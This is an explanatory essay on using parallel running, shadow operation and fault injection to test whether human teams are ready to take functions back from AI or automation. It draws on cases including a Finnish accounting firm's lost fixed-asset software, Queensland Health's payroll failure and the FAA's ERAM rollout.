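# Parallel running and shadow operation as tests of readiness before an AI returns functions to humans

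## What it means to hand a function back and test for readiness first

Parallel running and shadow operation are ways to find out whether a new operator can do a job before the old one leaves. Organisations have long used them when replacing one computer system with another. They can also be used to test whether a team of people is ready to take over from an AI. A function here is a continuing task whose output others depend on, such as paying staff, keeping aircraft apart or checking prescriptions. A handover is the transfer of authority over a function.

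Most handovers so far have been from people to software. The reverse happens when a supplier withdraws a system, a regulator objects to it, or the public wants people to make a certain kind of decision again. Stopping the AI is then easier than returning the work to people. Those who once did it may not have practised for years. Some have retired, and nobody trained successors, because there was nothing for a trainee to do. Any written procedures describe the work with the AI in it. In *Is Everything Broken?*, a post on the blog Rands in Repose, a writer who has run online services was "certain" that recent layoffs had removed people who knew how systems worked and had never written it down. He did not give a count.

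One of the two groups of writers who have raised the concern works on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of work to AI, with no single seizure of power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) traces a version of that idea to Kulveit and colleagues (2025) and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In the paper's example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook stays hungry. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a city wants people to run its benefits office again, and the AI stops at once as instructed but the payments stop too, the city has not achieved its goal even though the AI obeyed.

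The other group writes about human oversight. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article that the World Economic Forum publishes as its author's own view, starts from the rule that a person must be able to overrule a high-risk AI system. It argues that people learn to do this competently by doing the work, which the AI now does. The article closes by asking whether the person in the loop could still do the job without the AI, and answers that in many cases they could not. It cites no survey for this and relies instead on benchmark scores, older flight-simulator studies and a hypothetical lawyer who reviews contracts for two years without writing any. The question is still the right one, and a shadow trial is a way to investigate it with an actual team.

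### The outages of 2026

Several failures of AI services during 2026 gave a rough idea of how much people already rely on them. On 24 February Anthropic's Claude went down, and users filed more than 4,700 reports at the peak, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The 90 per cent figure was a startup founder's joke, not a measurement, but he added that he had just realised he had not typed a line of code in two months. After another Claude failure in March, a senior developer at Meta switched to tasks that involved no coding, according to Highload's *«Вже не можу писати код вручну»*, a Ukrainian report that relays Business Insider. He insisted that he still had the skill and that using the model was simply easier.

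ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual, even though single outages are common. Some Grok services stayed down for about three and a half hours. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Grok's owner confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre, OpenAI cited a routing error and Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue. It also reported that no public information confirmed a common cause. The tracking site Downdetector collected more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT alone, according to *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* (International Business Times). The coding tool Cursor also failed, because it runs on other companies' models. A second AI kept in reserve may likewise depend on the same supplier as the first.

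Complaint counts show that many people noticed, but not what work stopped or whether it mattered. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC argued that AI is still usually an accelerator and seldom a core component of how an application functions. If he is right, many organisations could take their work back today with some overtime.

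In a small diary study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go four working days without language models, and analysed the diaries and interviews of ten of them. The participants put off some tasks, dropped others, misjudged how long the rest would take and settled for rougher writing. The researchers interpret this as a sign of working habits that assume instant help, and decline to call it skill degradation. Yet all ten participants said that using the models had got in the way of acquiring skills, and one had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. Because the researchers picked these ten partly for their dependence, the study cannot show how common this is. It does show that people who lose access to AI may lack a routine for working without it, or may never have learned the skill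 they need.

### Why the human backup decays

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made the argument about missing skill in *Ironies of Automation*, using process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated normal operation and left a human operator to take over when something went wrong.

Her reasoning starts with manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and makes the process oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also depends on use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. The irony is that the operator has to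 take over when the process is already misbehaving and the job demands more skill than usual.

Watching the automation does not maintain the skill either. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She also worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may need the greatest spending on human training.

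This kind of loss, which goes unnoticed as long as the automation works, is usually called latent deskilling. Bainbridge's short paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how fast skill fades, though later researchers have measured losses after people worked with AI. A planned return is easier than the emergencies she described in one way and harder in another. She noted that people who controlled a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but her operators had only seconds or minutes to take over in an emergency. A hospital or tax office that takes a function back on purpose can allow months, and Bainbridge thought that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. However, her operators could expect the automatic system to resume once they had dealt with the fault, while staff who take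 a function back permanently have to keep performing it themselves.

### A few hours without the AI, or for good

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy illustrates the difference. It receives about a thousand prescriptions a day. Pharmacists used to check each one for wrong doses, allergies and drug interactions. For the past six years an AI has done the checking, while the pharmacists manage the stock and handle the few cases the AI refers to them.

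If the AI fails at ten in the morning and comes back at one, the pharmacists need a fallback. They check the urgent prescriptions by hand, hold the others until the afternoon and telephone an off-duty colleague. ITPro advises preparing another model, a reduced service or a temporary manual process for such cases, and testing it beforehand like any other continuity measure. The participants in the diary study improvised something similar when they postponed work until the four days were over.

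After a permanent return, the pharmacists must check a thousand prescriptions every day, including nights and holidays, and still do it well in the third year, after some of them have left and the hospital has had to train replacements. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) reports that organisations that remove an AI system find that skilled staff are scarce, unwritten knowledge has gone and people have lost confidence in their own judgement, though they tend to assume that human capability will come back by itself. The AI's past verdicts also remain in the records, where staff may take them for facts. In the pharmacy, that could be an allergy that the AI inferred and no doctor ever confirmed.

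Frimpong argues mostly from mechanism. One of his two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, and he acknowledges that there is no independently verified account of how Amazon hired afterwards. But his distinction between switching off an AI and recovering the function it performed holds without that case. Success in an outage drill is therefore weak evidence of readiness for a permanent return, because a team can get through a drill by postponing work. Conversely, pharmacists who would cope well with a permanent return after three months of preparation and with six new colleagues might do badly if the AI stopped working this afternoon.

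### The terms, in the pharmacy

Suppose the hospital has decided on a permanent return and wants to test first. In parallel running, the AI and the pharmacists check the same real prescriptions at the same time, and someone compares the results. When companies change computer systems this way, they normally rely on the old system until the new one has met its criteria, and they can go back to the old one if the new one fails. Parallel running costs more than a direct changeover because the work is done twice, but a direct changeover leaves nothing to go back to.

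Suppose that on one day the pharmacists stop 27 prescriptions and the AI stops 30, and that 22 of these are the same. That leaves 13 disagreements: eight prescriptions that only the AI stopped and five that only the pharmacists stopped. A senior pharmacist has to review all 13 before any is counted as an error by the pharmacists, because the AI may have raised a false alarm or missed something that a person saw. The comparison also can't detect a dangerous prescription that both sides let through.

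In shadow operation, one party has the authority to decide and act, while the other works on the same inputs without any power over the result. In software and medicine, "shadow mode" usually means that a new AI is being tested while humans keep the authority. When an AI returns a function, humans also hold the authority, but they are the ones being tested. In a hospital, for example, the pharmacists release the drugs while the AI that did the job until last month computes what it would have done. At an earlier stage, the hospital can reverse these roles, leaving the AI in charge and only recording the pharmacists' decisions, so that no patient is put at risk while the staff get used to the work.

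Fault injection deals with the blind spot, because the tester introduces an error deliberately and so knows the right answer in advance. The pharmacy might receive a prescription for a fictitious patient with a weekly dose of methotrexate written as a daily one, a mistake that can kill. Or the tester might take the allergy records offline for an hour. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for working out what is wrong. She also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. In the pharmacy, this warning applies to errors slipped into the AI's own advice but not to errors in a doctor's prescription, and the loss of trust matters if the AI is to keep other tasks in the same hospital.

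Before the trial starts, the hospital writes down its readiness criteria, the conditions that must be met before it hands the function over. One might be that pharmacists catch planted overdoses before release, with a pass threshold of, say, 95 out of every 100. Other criteria could cover how long patients wait for a drug, or whether there are enough trained people to staff the nights. The hospital also needs a rule for reversion, which means giving authority back to the AI if the trial goes badly. How many planted errors are needed for a trustworthy score is a statistical question. People disagree about who may set the pass threshold.

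A test can produce a false pass, which sends an unready team into the job and puts patients at risk. It can also produce a false fail, which leaves the work with the AI while pharmacists who were ready keep losing practice. Predictive validity is how closely test results match later performance in real work, and it depends heavily on what the AI is doing during the test.

### What the AI does while the humans are on trial

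The AI can log silently, checking every prescription and writing its results to a file that nobody in the pharmacy sees until later. The staff get no help, so the hospital can compare all of their unaided work with the AI's. This is ethically difficult because, if the AI logs a lethal dose at 10.04 and the drug reaches the ward at 11.00, the hospital had the means to prevent a death and chose not to look. Silent logging is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes do little harm or where another check comes later. The pharmacists also know about the log, and may take more care than usual.

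Or the AI may intervene, staying quiet until a pharmacist is about to release something dangerous and then blocking the release. This protects patients, and the blocks are a record of what the staff missed. But people who know the AI will catch their errors may check less carefully, and the trial then makes them look worse than they would be alone. If the hospital counts only the errors that reached a patient, the trial makes the pharmacists look better than they are, because they get credit for the AI's catches.

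Turning the AI off shows the hospital its pharmacists' unassisted performance, which is how well they do when the AI doesn't advise them, correct them or remain available as a backup. The hospital loses the live comparison. It can run the stored prescriptions through the AI afterwards to find what the pharmacists missed, but too late for the patients concerned. Because this arrangement carries the most risk, a cautious hospital would try it last and start with one quiet ward. Even then, the AI may not be completely out of reach. A pharmacist who knows that a manager can restart it within a minute still has a backup, and a week without the AI that ends on a known date is closer to a long outage than to a permanent return of the work to people.

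## An accounting team that lost its automation without a test

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm dropped older programs because its managers wanted one accounting platform for the whole company. One of these programs had done most of the accounting for clients' fixed assets, meaning the buildings, machines and vehicles that a business keeps for years. The new platform could not do this work, so it returned permanently to the accountants, who had to use spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how to do it.

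Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewed the staff while they were still struggling. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, added later interviews and a theory of how the staff had lost their skill. Neither paper describes a trial period before the team lost the software. The software had been in use for over a decade according to the first paper, and for seven years, from 2008 to 2015, according to the second.

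*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) points out that the software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. But like the AI in the pharmacy, it had performed a whole professional task almost without error for years.

### What the software did

A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years of use, and accountants call each year's share depreciation. Finnish companies commonly calculate it twice, according to Microsoft's documentation for its accounting software. The first method deducts the same amount every year, and companies post that amount in the ledger. The second deducts a percentage of the remaining value. Tax law requires companies to calculate the accumulated difference between the two and post it in the ledger too.

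A machine that costs €100,000 and should last ten years depreciates by €10,000 a year in the accounts. If the tax calculation takes 25 per cent of the remaining value each year, it gives €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. The accumulated depreciation difference is then €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. In the fifth year the tax figure is about €7,900, less than the €10,000 in the accounts, so the difference starts to shrink. The posting matters because a company can't deduct more for tax than it has recorded as an expense, according to the accounting firm Azets.

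A company may enter depreciation in its accounts without deducting all of it for tax, but it must then report the unused part on a separate form, the Finnish Tax Administration's *12A Specification of unused tax depreciation (3016)*. The rules change often and come with little practical guidance. A mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace to its source.

An accountant typed the purchase price and the depreciation method into the software. The program did both calculations, allocated the differences to the assets and produced a report that looked exactly like the official tax form. It also prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant told the researchers that she pasted these into her replies. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed.

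### The step nobody knew about

Before the change, the accountants told the project which features they wanted in the new system. Their requests had little effect, partly because they could not say what they needed. The planners discussed and left out a "luxury feature" that turned out to be the allocation of depreciation differences. One accountant said afterwards that the staff had not known that the old software did this, or that anyone had to do it.

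The firm kept sending out reports as before, but without the allocation. The tax office and clients noticed first and asked why balance sheets did not match. The 2018 paper gives several months as the time before problems appeared and two years as the period without allocations, and it quotes an accountant who remembered a year. One client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers now. An accountant said that the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected the figures.

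The missing allocation is better explained by a bad inventory of tasks than by forgotten skills. If managers list a function's tasks by asking the staff what they do, the list will leave out whatever the software does unprompted. A better inventory starts from the outputs. Someone takes every line of every report, finds out which calculation and inputs produce it, and writes down who will do that calculation after the change. In 2015 the firm still had the software, its manual and a vendor who could answer questions. Checking the tax form this way would probably have revealed the allocation in an afternoon, though it would not have taught anyone to do it.

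### Lost skills and skills never learned

Two of the accountants, whom the 2023 paper calls Sue and Amy, had different problems. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years and had done fixed-asset accounting before the software arrived, had lost a skill. Amy, who belongs to the later generation that worried Bainbridge, joined at about the time the firm introduced the software. In 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concluded that she had never had the manual skills, but the 2023 paper credits her with experience of standard cases, though not with Sue's depth.

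A firm that wants to return work to people has to know how many of them once knew the work and how many never learned it, which an average test score for the team would not show. Someone like Sue may need a refresher and some practice, and may still sense that a figure looks wrong. Someone like Amy needs to be trained from the beginning, with difficult cases and a person who can teach them.

When the firm bought the software, it appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and was supposed to pass the knowledge on. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterward. The head of the unit also knew the subject well, and she was surprised when an accountant could tell her only that the numbers in a tax report came from the software. In 2015 the firm therefore still had some knowledge, but the people who had to do the work had little of it.

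Nobody had noticed the deskilling because it had no visible effect on the firm's work. The tax office, which used to query the firm's reports frequently, had almost stopped, and the auditors did not complain. The managers never assessed what the accountants could do unaided, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the accountants themselves may not even have been conscious of the loss. In an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025), Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, called the system in a way "too perfect". His colleague Joona Ruissalo suggested regular audits in which employees have to justify the system's outputs, and training sessions without the automation. Either might have revealed the problem years earlier, but the firm tried neither, so its case can't show how well they work.

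### How reliance fed on itself

The 2023 paper explains the loss through four feedback loops, which all start with how burdensome the task is. In what Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the mindfulness loop, an accountant reduces the burden by doing the work attentively until it becomes easy, but learning takes time. In the reliance loop, the accountant lets the software do the work and gets relief at once. Both are balancing loops, meaning they push the burden back down. They compete because once the software has removed the burden, there is little reason to learn the task.

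The other two loops are reinforcing, so a change in one direction leads to more change in that direction. When the software makes no mistakes, accountants become complacent. They stop following what it does, keeping up with tax law and checking its reports. As their skill declines, the task becomes harder to do by hand, and they have more reason to rely on the software. Amy remembered tuning out during internal training because the program would apply the new rules anyway.

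Managers go through something similar. The time that accountants save improves the firm's results, and the managers see no harm, so they stop insisting that people maintain their skills. The accountants then pay even less attention. At this firm, the outside courses were compulsory only for the key user.

The accountants could press a key to see the steps behind what the software was doing, but they seldom did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this function may even have encouraged reliance on the software, because the staff felt that an explanation was there if they ever needed one.

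The loops are a diagram without numbers, so they do not predict how fast a team will lose a skill. The researchers built the diagram from this one case, then showed it to four people at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem and found the diagram useful. Their responses make the diagram plausible but do not test whether it is correct.

### Rebuilding the work from old reports

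The firm still depended on the old vendor's knowledge after it stopped using the vendor's software. It hired consultants from the vendor to work on the reports that clients and the tax office had questioned. They traced the missing differences with a spreadsheet model and produced correct tax reports.

The accountants, meanwhile, tried to work out what the software had done. They copied its finished tax report into a spreadsheet and looked for the calculations that led to those figures. They could also still open the old program offline and compare their new calculations with past data for long-standing clients. This comparison was a late substitute for a parallel run, using old cases with known answers, and it helped them resolve some relatively simple cases.

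Copying was not enough, because a formula that reproduces last year's figure may still rest on a wrong reading of the law. The accountants studied the software's manual and the regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret tax law. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent people to courses at the chamber of commerce, this time with compulsory attendance. The team wrote manuals for complex cases and for new employees. By the middle of 2017, roughly two years after the change, skills were clearly improving. That judgement comes from interviews, and the researchers report no test of it.

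Reconstruction was possible because each figure followed from a few inputs by a rule that somebody had once programmed. A machine-learning model may contain no such rule. Staff could learn to imitate its past decisions without understanding the reasons for them, and would not know how to handle a new kind of case. An organisation that may take work back from such a model therefore has a stronger reason to record how its experts make decisions while it still employs them.

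### How much the interviews can show

The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, including staff of the software vendor. Only three of them, two accountants and their superior, had worked with both the old and the new system. By 2023 the researchers had done 25 interviews and counted four employees who had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Their accounts agreed, but they were recalling past events, and no one had measured their skills before or after they lost the software. Experimenters have since taken such measurements with doctors who lost an AI aid. The key user also left, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from forgetting and how much from losing that one person. The 2018 paper proposes comparing similar firms that kept and dropped the same software, which would help separate the two causes.

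The staff thought automation had made their work more enjoyable. Sue, who had mostly done basic accounting with some fixed-asset work on the side, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The staff asked for the automation back, but the managers refused at first, saying that accountants should have this competence themselves. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

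The decision frustrated the accounting manager too, but he also called the change a good "return to the roots". People who understand the calculation can tell when a result makes no sense, and he said he could never undervalue such know-how. He still expected the business to automate further because its profit margins were so thin. In 2024 Rinta-Kahila reported that the manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for catching his team off guard. His position seems coherent, since a firm can want both the software and people who could manage without it, as long as it is willing to pay for both.

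### What a parallel year would have caught

If the firm had kept the old software for one more financial year while the accountants prepared the same clients' figures by hand, as payroll departments do when they change systems, it would almost certainly have noticed the missing allocation. The current version of the main tax form, the Finnish Tax Administration's *Varaukset, arvonmuutokset ja kuluvan käyttöomaisuuden poistot 2026* (2026), has two lines for the depreciation difference. For the €100,000 machine, the software would have reported a difference of €15,000 after the first year, and the accountants none.

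This depends on comparing the right figures. If the firm had compared only the ordinary depreciation in the ledger, both sides would have shown €10,000 and the trial would have looked like a success. A trial that ended before the annual tax reports were due could also have missed the problem.

A year of parallel running would also have exposed spreadsheet mistakes and assets in the wrong tax category, and shown how many hours the manual work took. Someone would have had to explain each difference between the manual and automated figures, so the managers would have learned before a client did that some accountants could not say where the figures came from.

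Rare transactions are different. The researchers' notes give the scrapping of assets as an example. If a type of transaction occurs once in five years on average, there is roughly a four-in-five chance that a given year contains none. The firm could have filled this gap with old cases from its archive, much as the accountants later had to.

The comparison would also have missed errors that both sides shared, such as a wrong purchase price supplied by the client. Azets warns that errors in depreciation may become visible only in later years, and for a client whose assets were all new, the difference would not yet have begun to shrink.

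Changes in tax law are harder to classify. During the trial, the vendor would have kept updating the software, so the accountants would have discovered any new rule they had overlooked when their results disagreed with the software's. After the trial, they would have had to find out about new rules themselves, and a year of good trial results would not have shown that they could.

The accountants might also have passed the test by copying the two lines for the depreciation difference from the software's report without knowing what the lines were for. The firm could have prevented this by making them finish their own figures before they saw the software's. It would also have had to watch who did the work, because if the key user had handled the difficult clients during the trial, the reports might have matched all year and the team would still have been unready when that person resigned.

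## Running old and new systems together in payroll and air traffic control

An organisation can run two systems in parallel and still fail to catch problems that emerge after the switch. Queensland Health, which runs the public hospitals of an Australian state, compared its old and new payroll systems before it switched in March 2010. Many staff then received too much pay, too little or none. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took longer to replace the computers it used to control high-altitude flights. Controllers first used the new system on real traffic in quiet hours, with the old one kept available as a backup. In both cases new software replaced old software, but people taking over from an AI could compare results and prepare to switch back in much the same way.

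Queensland Health pays about 78,000 people a total of about A$210 million every second Wednesday. Their pay depends on about 24,000 combinations of 13 awards (binding sets of pay rules for particular occupations) and more than 200 allowances, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010). The old payroll program, LATTICE, had been in use since 1997, and its supplier stopped supporting it in 2008. The state hired IBM to replace it by August 2008 for A$6.19 million, but had paid IBM more than A$21 million by the time the new system started. In *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (2013), the retired judge Chesterman counted ten aborted attempts to deliver the new system before it started.

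### Comparing pay line by line

In a parallel pay run, payroll staff enter the same rosters, leave and overtime into both systems for the same fortnight, but only the old system pays anyone. The staff then compare each employee's two payslips line by line.

A hypothetical nurse earns A$40 an hour. In one fortnight she works 76 ordinary hours, eight of them on a Sunday, and four hours of overtime. Her award adds 75 per cent for Sunday hours and pays overtime at time and a half.

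| Line of the payslip | Old system | New system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours | A$3,040 | A$3,040 | 0 |
| Sunday addition | A$240 | A$160 | −A$80 |
| Overtime | A$240 | A$320 | +A$80 |
| Gross pay | A$3,520 | A$3,520 | 0 |

The new system has two rules wrong. It adds only 50 per cent for Sundays and pays overtime at double time, and the mistakes happen to cancel out on this payslip. Someone who compared only gross pay would pass it. In the next fortnight the nurse works a Sunday but no overtime, and the system underpays her by A$80.

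As with the pharmacy's disagreements, someone has to find the reason for every difference. A clerk may have typed a roster differently the second time, or one system may have received a late shift change that the other did not. Until the testers have sorted the differences by cause, they can learn little from the number of mismatches about whether the new system is ready.

Testers usually agree on a tolerance, the largest difference they will ignore. A cent or two per line allows for rounding. A tolerance on the total is a much weaker check, because one per cent of A$210 million is A$2.1 million, enough to underpay 4,200 people by A$500 each, or more people if overpayments to others offset the shortfall.

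### What Queensland Health compared

The project came closest to this method in July 2009, when testers compared individual pays for about 7,800 employees, a tenth of the total, drawn from all employee types. Even a sample that large can miss a rule that applies to only a few employees. The sample size needed to detect rare errors can be calculated.

Two further exercises compared only the average of the fortnightly totals. After the first stage of parallel testing, the two systems' totals still differed by A$1.2 million after adjustments. That is about 0.6 per cent of a normal payroll, so it would have met a one per cent tolerance. In February 2010 the gap was only A$30,000, less than 40 cents for each of 78,000 people. But that comparison left out casual staff and overtime, so the smaller gap did not show that anyone had fixed the earlier problem.

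After the launch, casual staff reported significant problems with their rosters and pay. Chesterman's report explains that they were at particular risk because they had no contracted hours. If a permanent employee's roster was missing, the system could still calculate a basic payment from their contracted hours, but a casual employee went unpaid unless someone entered a claim for the hours worked. The February comparison had therefore excluded one of the groups most likely to suffer from a mistake.

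The Queensland Audit Office gives the size of these gaps but no acceptable limit. Early in the project, Janette Jones, who later ran the payroll operation, wrote in a memorandum that the tests should assure that future payments would be "correct to a reasonable level similar to, or improved on" those of the old systems. This aim is sensible, but people who accepted it could still disagree about whether A$1.2 million was too much.

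The individual comparison was also out of date, because it took place more than eight months before the launch and the developers changed the system many times afterwards. SAP, which made the new payroll software, recommended comparing a full pay run before the switch. The project board refused because of the size and complexity of the task. The audit office concluded that the testers should at least have compared individual pays for another sample.

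### How the pass threshold moved

Staff also ran prepared test cases to check that the system met its users' needs. Testers graded each defect by severity. Severity 1 was a "showstopper", severity 2 a major fault such as a wrong pay rule, severity 3 a minor fault with a workaround, and severity 4 a cosmetic fault. Under the original readiness criterion, the system could leave this stage only when the developers had resolved every severity 1 and severity 2 defect.

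The board loosened this criterion in several steps. In May 2009 it agreed to ignore the existing severity labels and consider only whether a problem needed solving before launch. In July it revised the severity definitions, and some severity 2 defects became severity 3. The fourth round of testing began in September with 11 severity 2 defects outstanding, although the entry rule allowed none. That round produced 1,007 defect reports, 805 of them major and 14 showstoppers.

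On 24 December a contract change replaced the exit criterion. The system now needed only to be free of severity 1 defects and to have a "comprehensive management plan" for the others. As Chesterman points out, the same document deemed the system to have passed.

Some regrading was defensible. The test manager, Brett Cowan, estimated that about a fifth of the reported defects were duplicates or false alarms. David Manfield, an expert witness at the inquiry, accepted that a project may change a defect's grade if the board considers the change and it is well documented, but he objected to changing grades and criteria wholesale. One defect, which slowed the roster program, Workbrain, when staff published rosters, was regraded from severity 2 to severity 3. It was still unfixed at launch and contributed to delays in the first pay run.

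Cowan's report of January 2010 still listed 26 known defects of the two most serious grades. His team had tested about 60 per cent of the situations the system would meet in real use, and he expected the other 40 per cent to contain defects too. He told the managers they could either delay the launch for a full test of the whole system or accept an unknown number of faults in live use. The board let the system proceed. The British bank TSB's sign-off of its own migration also raises the question of whether those who want to launch should be able to move a threshold.

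### Faults that took three pay runs to appear

The new system's first pay arrived on 24 March 2010. Jane Stewart, who worked on payroll at CorpTech, the state's technology agency, considered that run a success. But it included no corrections to earlier fortnights' pay, because the new system had not yet paid any earlier fortnights.

These corrections began with the second run, in early April. Overnight processing slowed, and errors in the data passing between the roster and payroll programs increased faster than anyone had expected. In the third run, staff found that a message on their screens could show that the system had accepted a timesheet when it had not, or the reverse. People who doubted the message repeatedly resubmitted the timesheet, which slowed the system further. CorpTech had to bring in two specialists to complete the run, and Stewart told the inquiry that without them staff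 would have gone unpaid.

A parallel run of one fortnight could have missed much of this, even if every line of every payslip was compared. The trial needed several consecutive fortnights so that mistakes, late forms and shift changes from one could affect pay in the next. The same applies to other functions. A benefits office that tests its staff for a month will see them make decisions but may not see how they handle the resulting appeals.

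About 44,000 pay adjustments were outstanding at the end of each pay cycle in April 2010, falling to 16,644 by August, according to the trade publication CIO's report on a later audit. One employee may need several adjustments, so these are not counts of employees. Stewart did not consider the system stable until about November 2011.

Chesterman's report puts the expected cost of the working payroll system at about A$1.2 billion over eight years. This sum is the one most often given as the cost of the failure, as in iTnews' *QLD Health payroll bungle to cost $1.25 billion*, but paying 78,000 people correctly would also have cost a great deal. The number of payroll staff, which rose from about 650 to 1,010 by May 2012, is a better sign of the extra burden.

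### Why two systems can agree and both be wrong

Even a complete line-by-line match with LATTICE would not have shown that the new system paid people correctly, because the new system might have repeated LATTICE's mistakes. LATTICE could not handle all the awards, so in its last eight pay cycles payroll staff had to rework the pay of about 20 per cent of employees. A new system that applied those awards correctly would have produced different results.

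If the testers had compared the new system's results with pay that staff had already corrected, the system would have had to match the judgement of individual payroll officers, who could differ from one another. The Queensland Audit Office notes that these manual corrections were open to staff's interpretation of awards and allowances.

Agreement between the old and new systems is stronger evidence when they make mistakes independently. Suppose each system gets 20 payslips in 1,000 wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated, both systems will get the same payslip wrong less than once in 1,000 on average, and they will seldom produce the same wrong amount, so agreement is strong evidence that the pay is right.

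Suppose that 15 of each system's 20 mistakes are identical, because the person who set up the new system copied a misreading of an award from the old one. The other five mistakes in each system are its own, so the comparison shows ten differences and 99 per cent agreement. After the testers investigate and correct all ten, the systems agree on every payslip, but 15 employees still receive the wrong pay.

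Someone has to work out the right answer independently. In payroll, a specialist could read the awards and calculate the pay for a sample of employees without seeing either system's result. This is slow, so it suits a sample better than a whole workforce. The specialist can also misread an award, but is less likely to repeat a mistake that somebody programmed years earlier.

People who learn a function from an AI's past decisions, as the Finnish accountants learned from their old program's reports, would tend to share its mistakes.

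### Live traffic in quiet hours

A payroll department can calculate pay with both the old and new systems, compare the results the next day and pay people only once. Because air traffic controllers cannot wait for a comparison before telling a pilot to climb, the last stages of their trials have to use the new system for real.

The FAA's En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM) system supports controllers who handle high-altitude flights. It replaced 40-year-old hardware and software, a backup system and more than 800 workstations at 20 control centres, according to the summary of *Weaknesses In Program And Contract Management Contribute To ERAM Delays* (US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2012). The FAA had planned to equip all 20 centres by the end of 2010 but didn't finish until 2015. The Office of Inspector General (2012) attributes the delay to software problems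 that appeared early at the two main test sites, Salt Lake City and Seattle.

The delay of about five years was a poor result for the schedule, but the test sites were there partly to allow such a delay. Problems at two centres held up the rollout to the others before all 20 depended on the new system. Queensland Health, by contrast, switched its whole workforce to its new payroll system on one day.

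Queensland had first tried the same payroll software at its Department of Housing, which had between 1,200 and 1,300 employees and one award structure, compared with 78,000 employees and 13 awards at Queensland Health. The trial still gave useful warnings. The department had not fully understood how the change would affect it, support after the launch was inadequate, and pay runs took so long that they locked users out. IBM committed to addressing these problems at Queensland Health, but the audit office found that all of them happened again.

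By trying a system on live traffic, controllers find out whether they can read the display quickly, whether the system responds in time and what happens when they make a correction in the middle of other work. A comparison of stored results cannot show these things. But controllers have no equivalent of the second payslip that payroll staff can check against. If the old and new computers both place an aircraft slightly wrongly, the error may go unnoticed unless another source gives a different position.

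A live trial in quiet hours puts fewer aircraft at risk if something fails and gives controllers more time to respond, but it doesn't test the system under its heaviest load. A program that keeps up with 50 aircraft at three in the morning may fall behind with 300 in the afternoon. Workbrain had a similar problem, because entering data took longer than IBM's tests had projected, partly due to a heavier daily load than anyone had anticipated. A live trial therefore has to move into busier periods step by step, rather than going straight from a successful night to a whole day.

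Even a long trial does not reveal every fault. Carey's *IG Urges FAA Action To Prevent ERAM Outages* reports that the department's inspector general later counted seven ERAM outages since 2014 and still considered the system vulnerable.

### Going back when a trial goes badly

Keeping the old system running makes it possible to return to it, but staff also need a rule for when and how to do so. In a control centre trying a new system at night, for example, the rule might require the shift supervisor to switch back if any screen stops updating for 30 seconds, or if the new system twice in an hour attaches one aircraft's details to another. The supervisor should not need permission from the project's managers, who may be asleep and have reasons to want the trial to continue.

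The old system also needs a record of what has happened since the switch. If controllers have changed the routes of 12 aircraft in the new system, someone must transfer those changes to the old one or enter them again. Controllers can rehearse this and time it. If it takes four minutes, the centre should limit traffic during the trial to what its controllers can handle safely for four minutes without the updated routes in the old system.

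A payroll office can take days to return to its old program, but it faces the same difficulty. After four weeks, the old program is missing all the new employees, leave and corrections entered in that time. Each further pay run makes going back more work.

Queensland Health's managers doubted they could rely on their old system, LATTICE. Chesterman found that fear of it collapsing dominated the decision to launch. Board members believed they had almost no choice, and Manfield described their attitude as "Plan A or die". The danger was real, since LATTICE had no supplier support and could not easily take in new employment agreements. But Philip Hood, who led the team that maintained it, said CorpTech would have continued to support it if the launch had not gone ahead. Jones thought it could probably have lasted another six months, although she expected a proper repair of the new system to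 take much longer.

Chesterman concluded that the managers should have postponed the launch and arranged more support for LATTICE if necessary. They had no such support ready when they needed it, and the audit office found that they also had no contingency plan for missing or incorrect pay.

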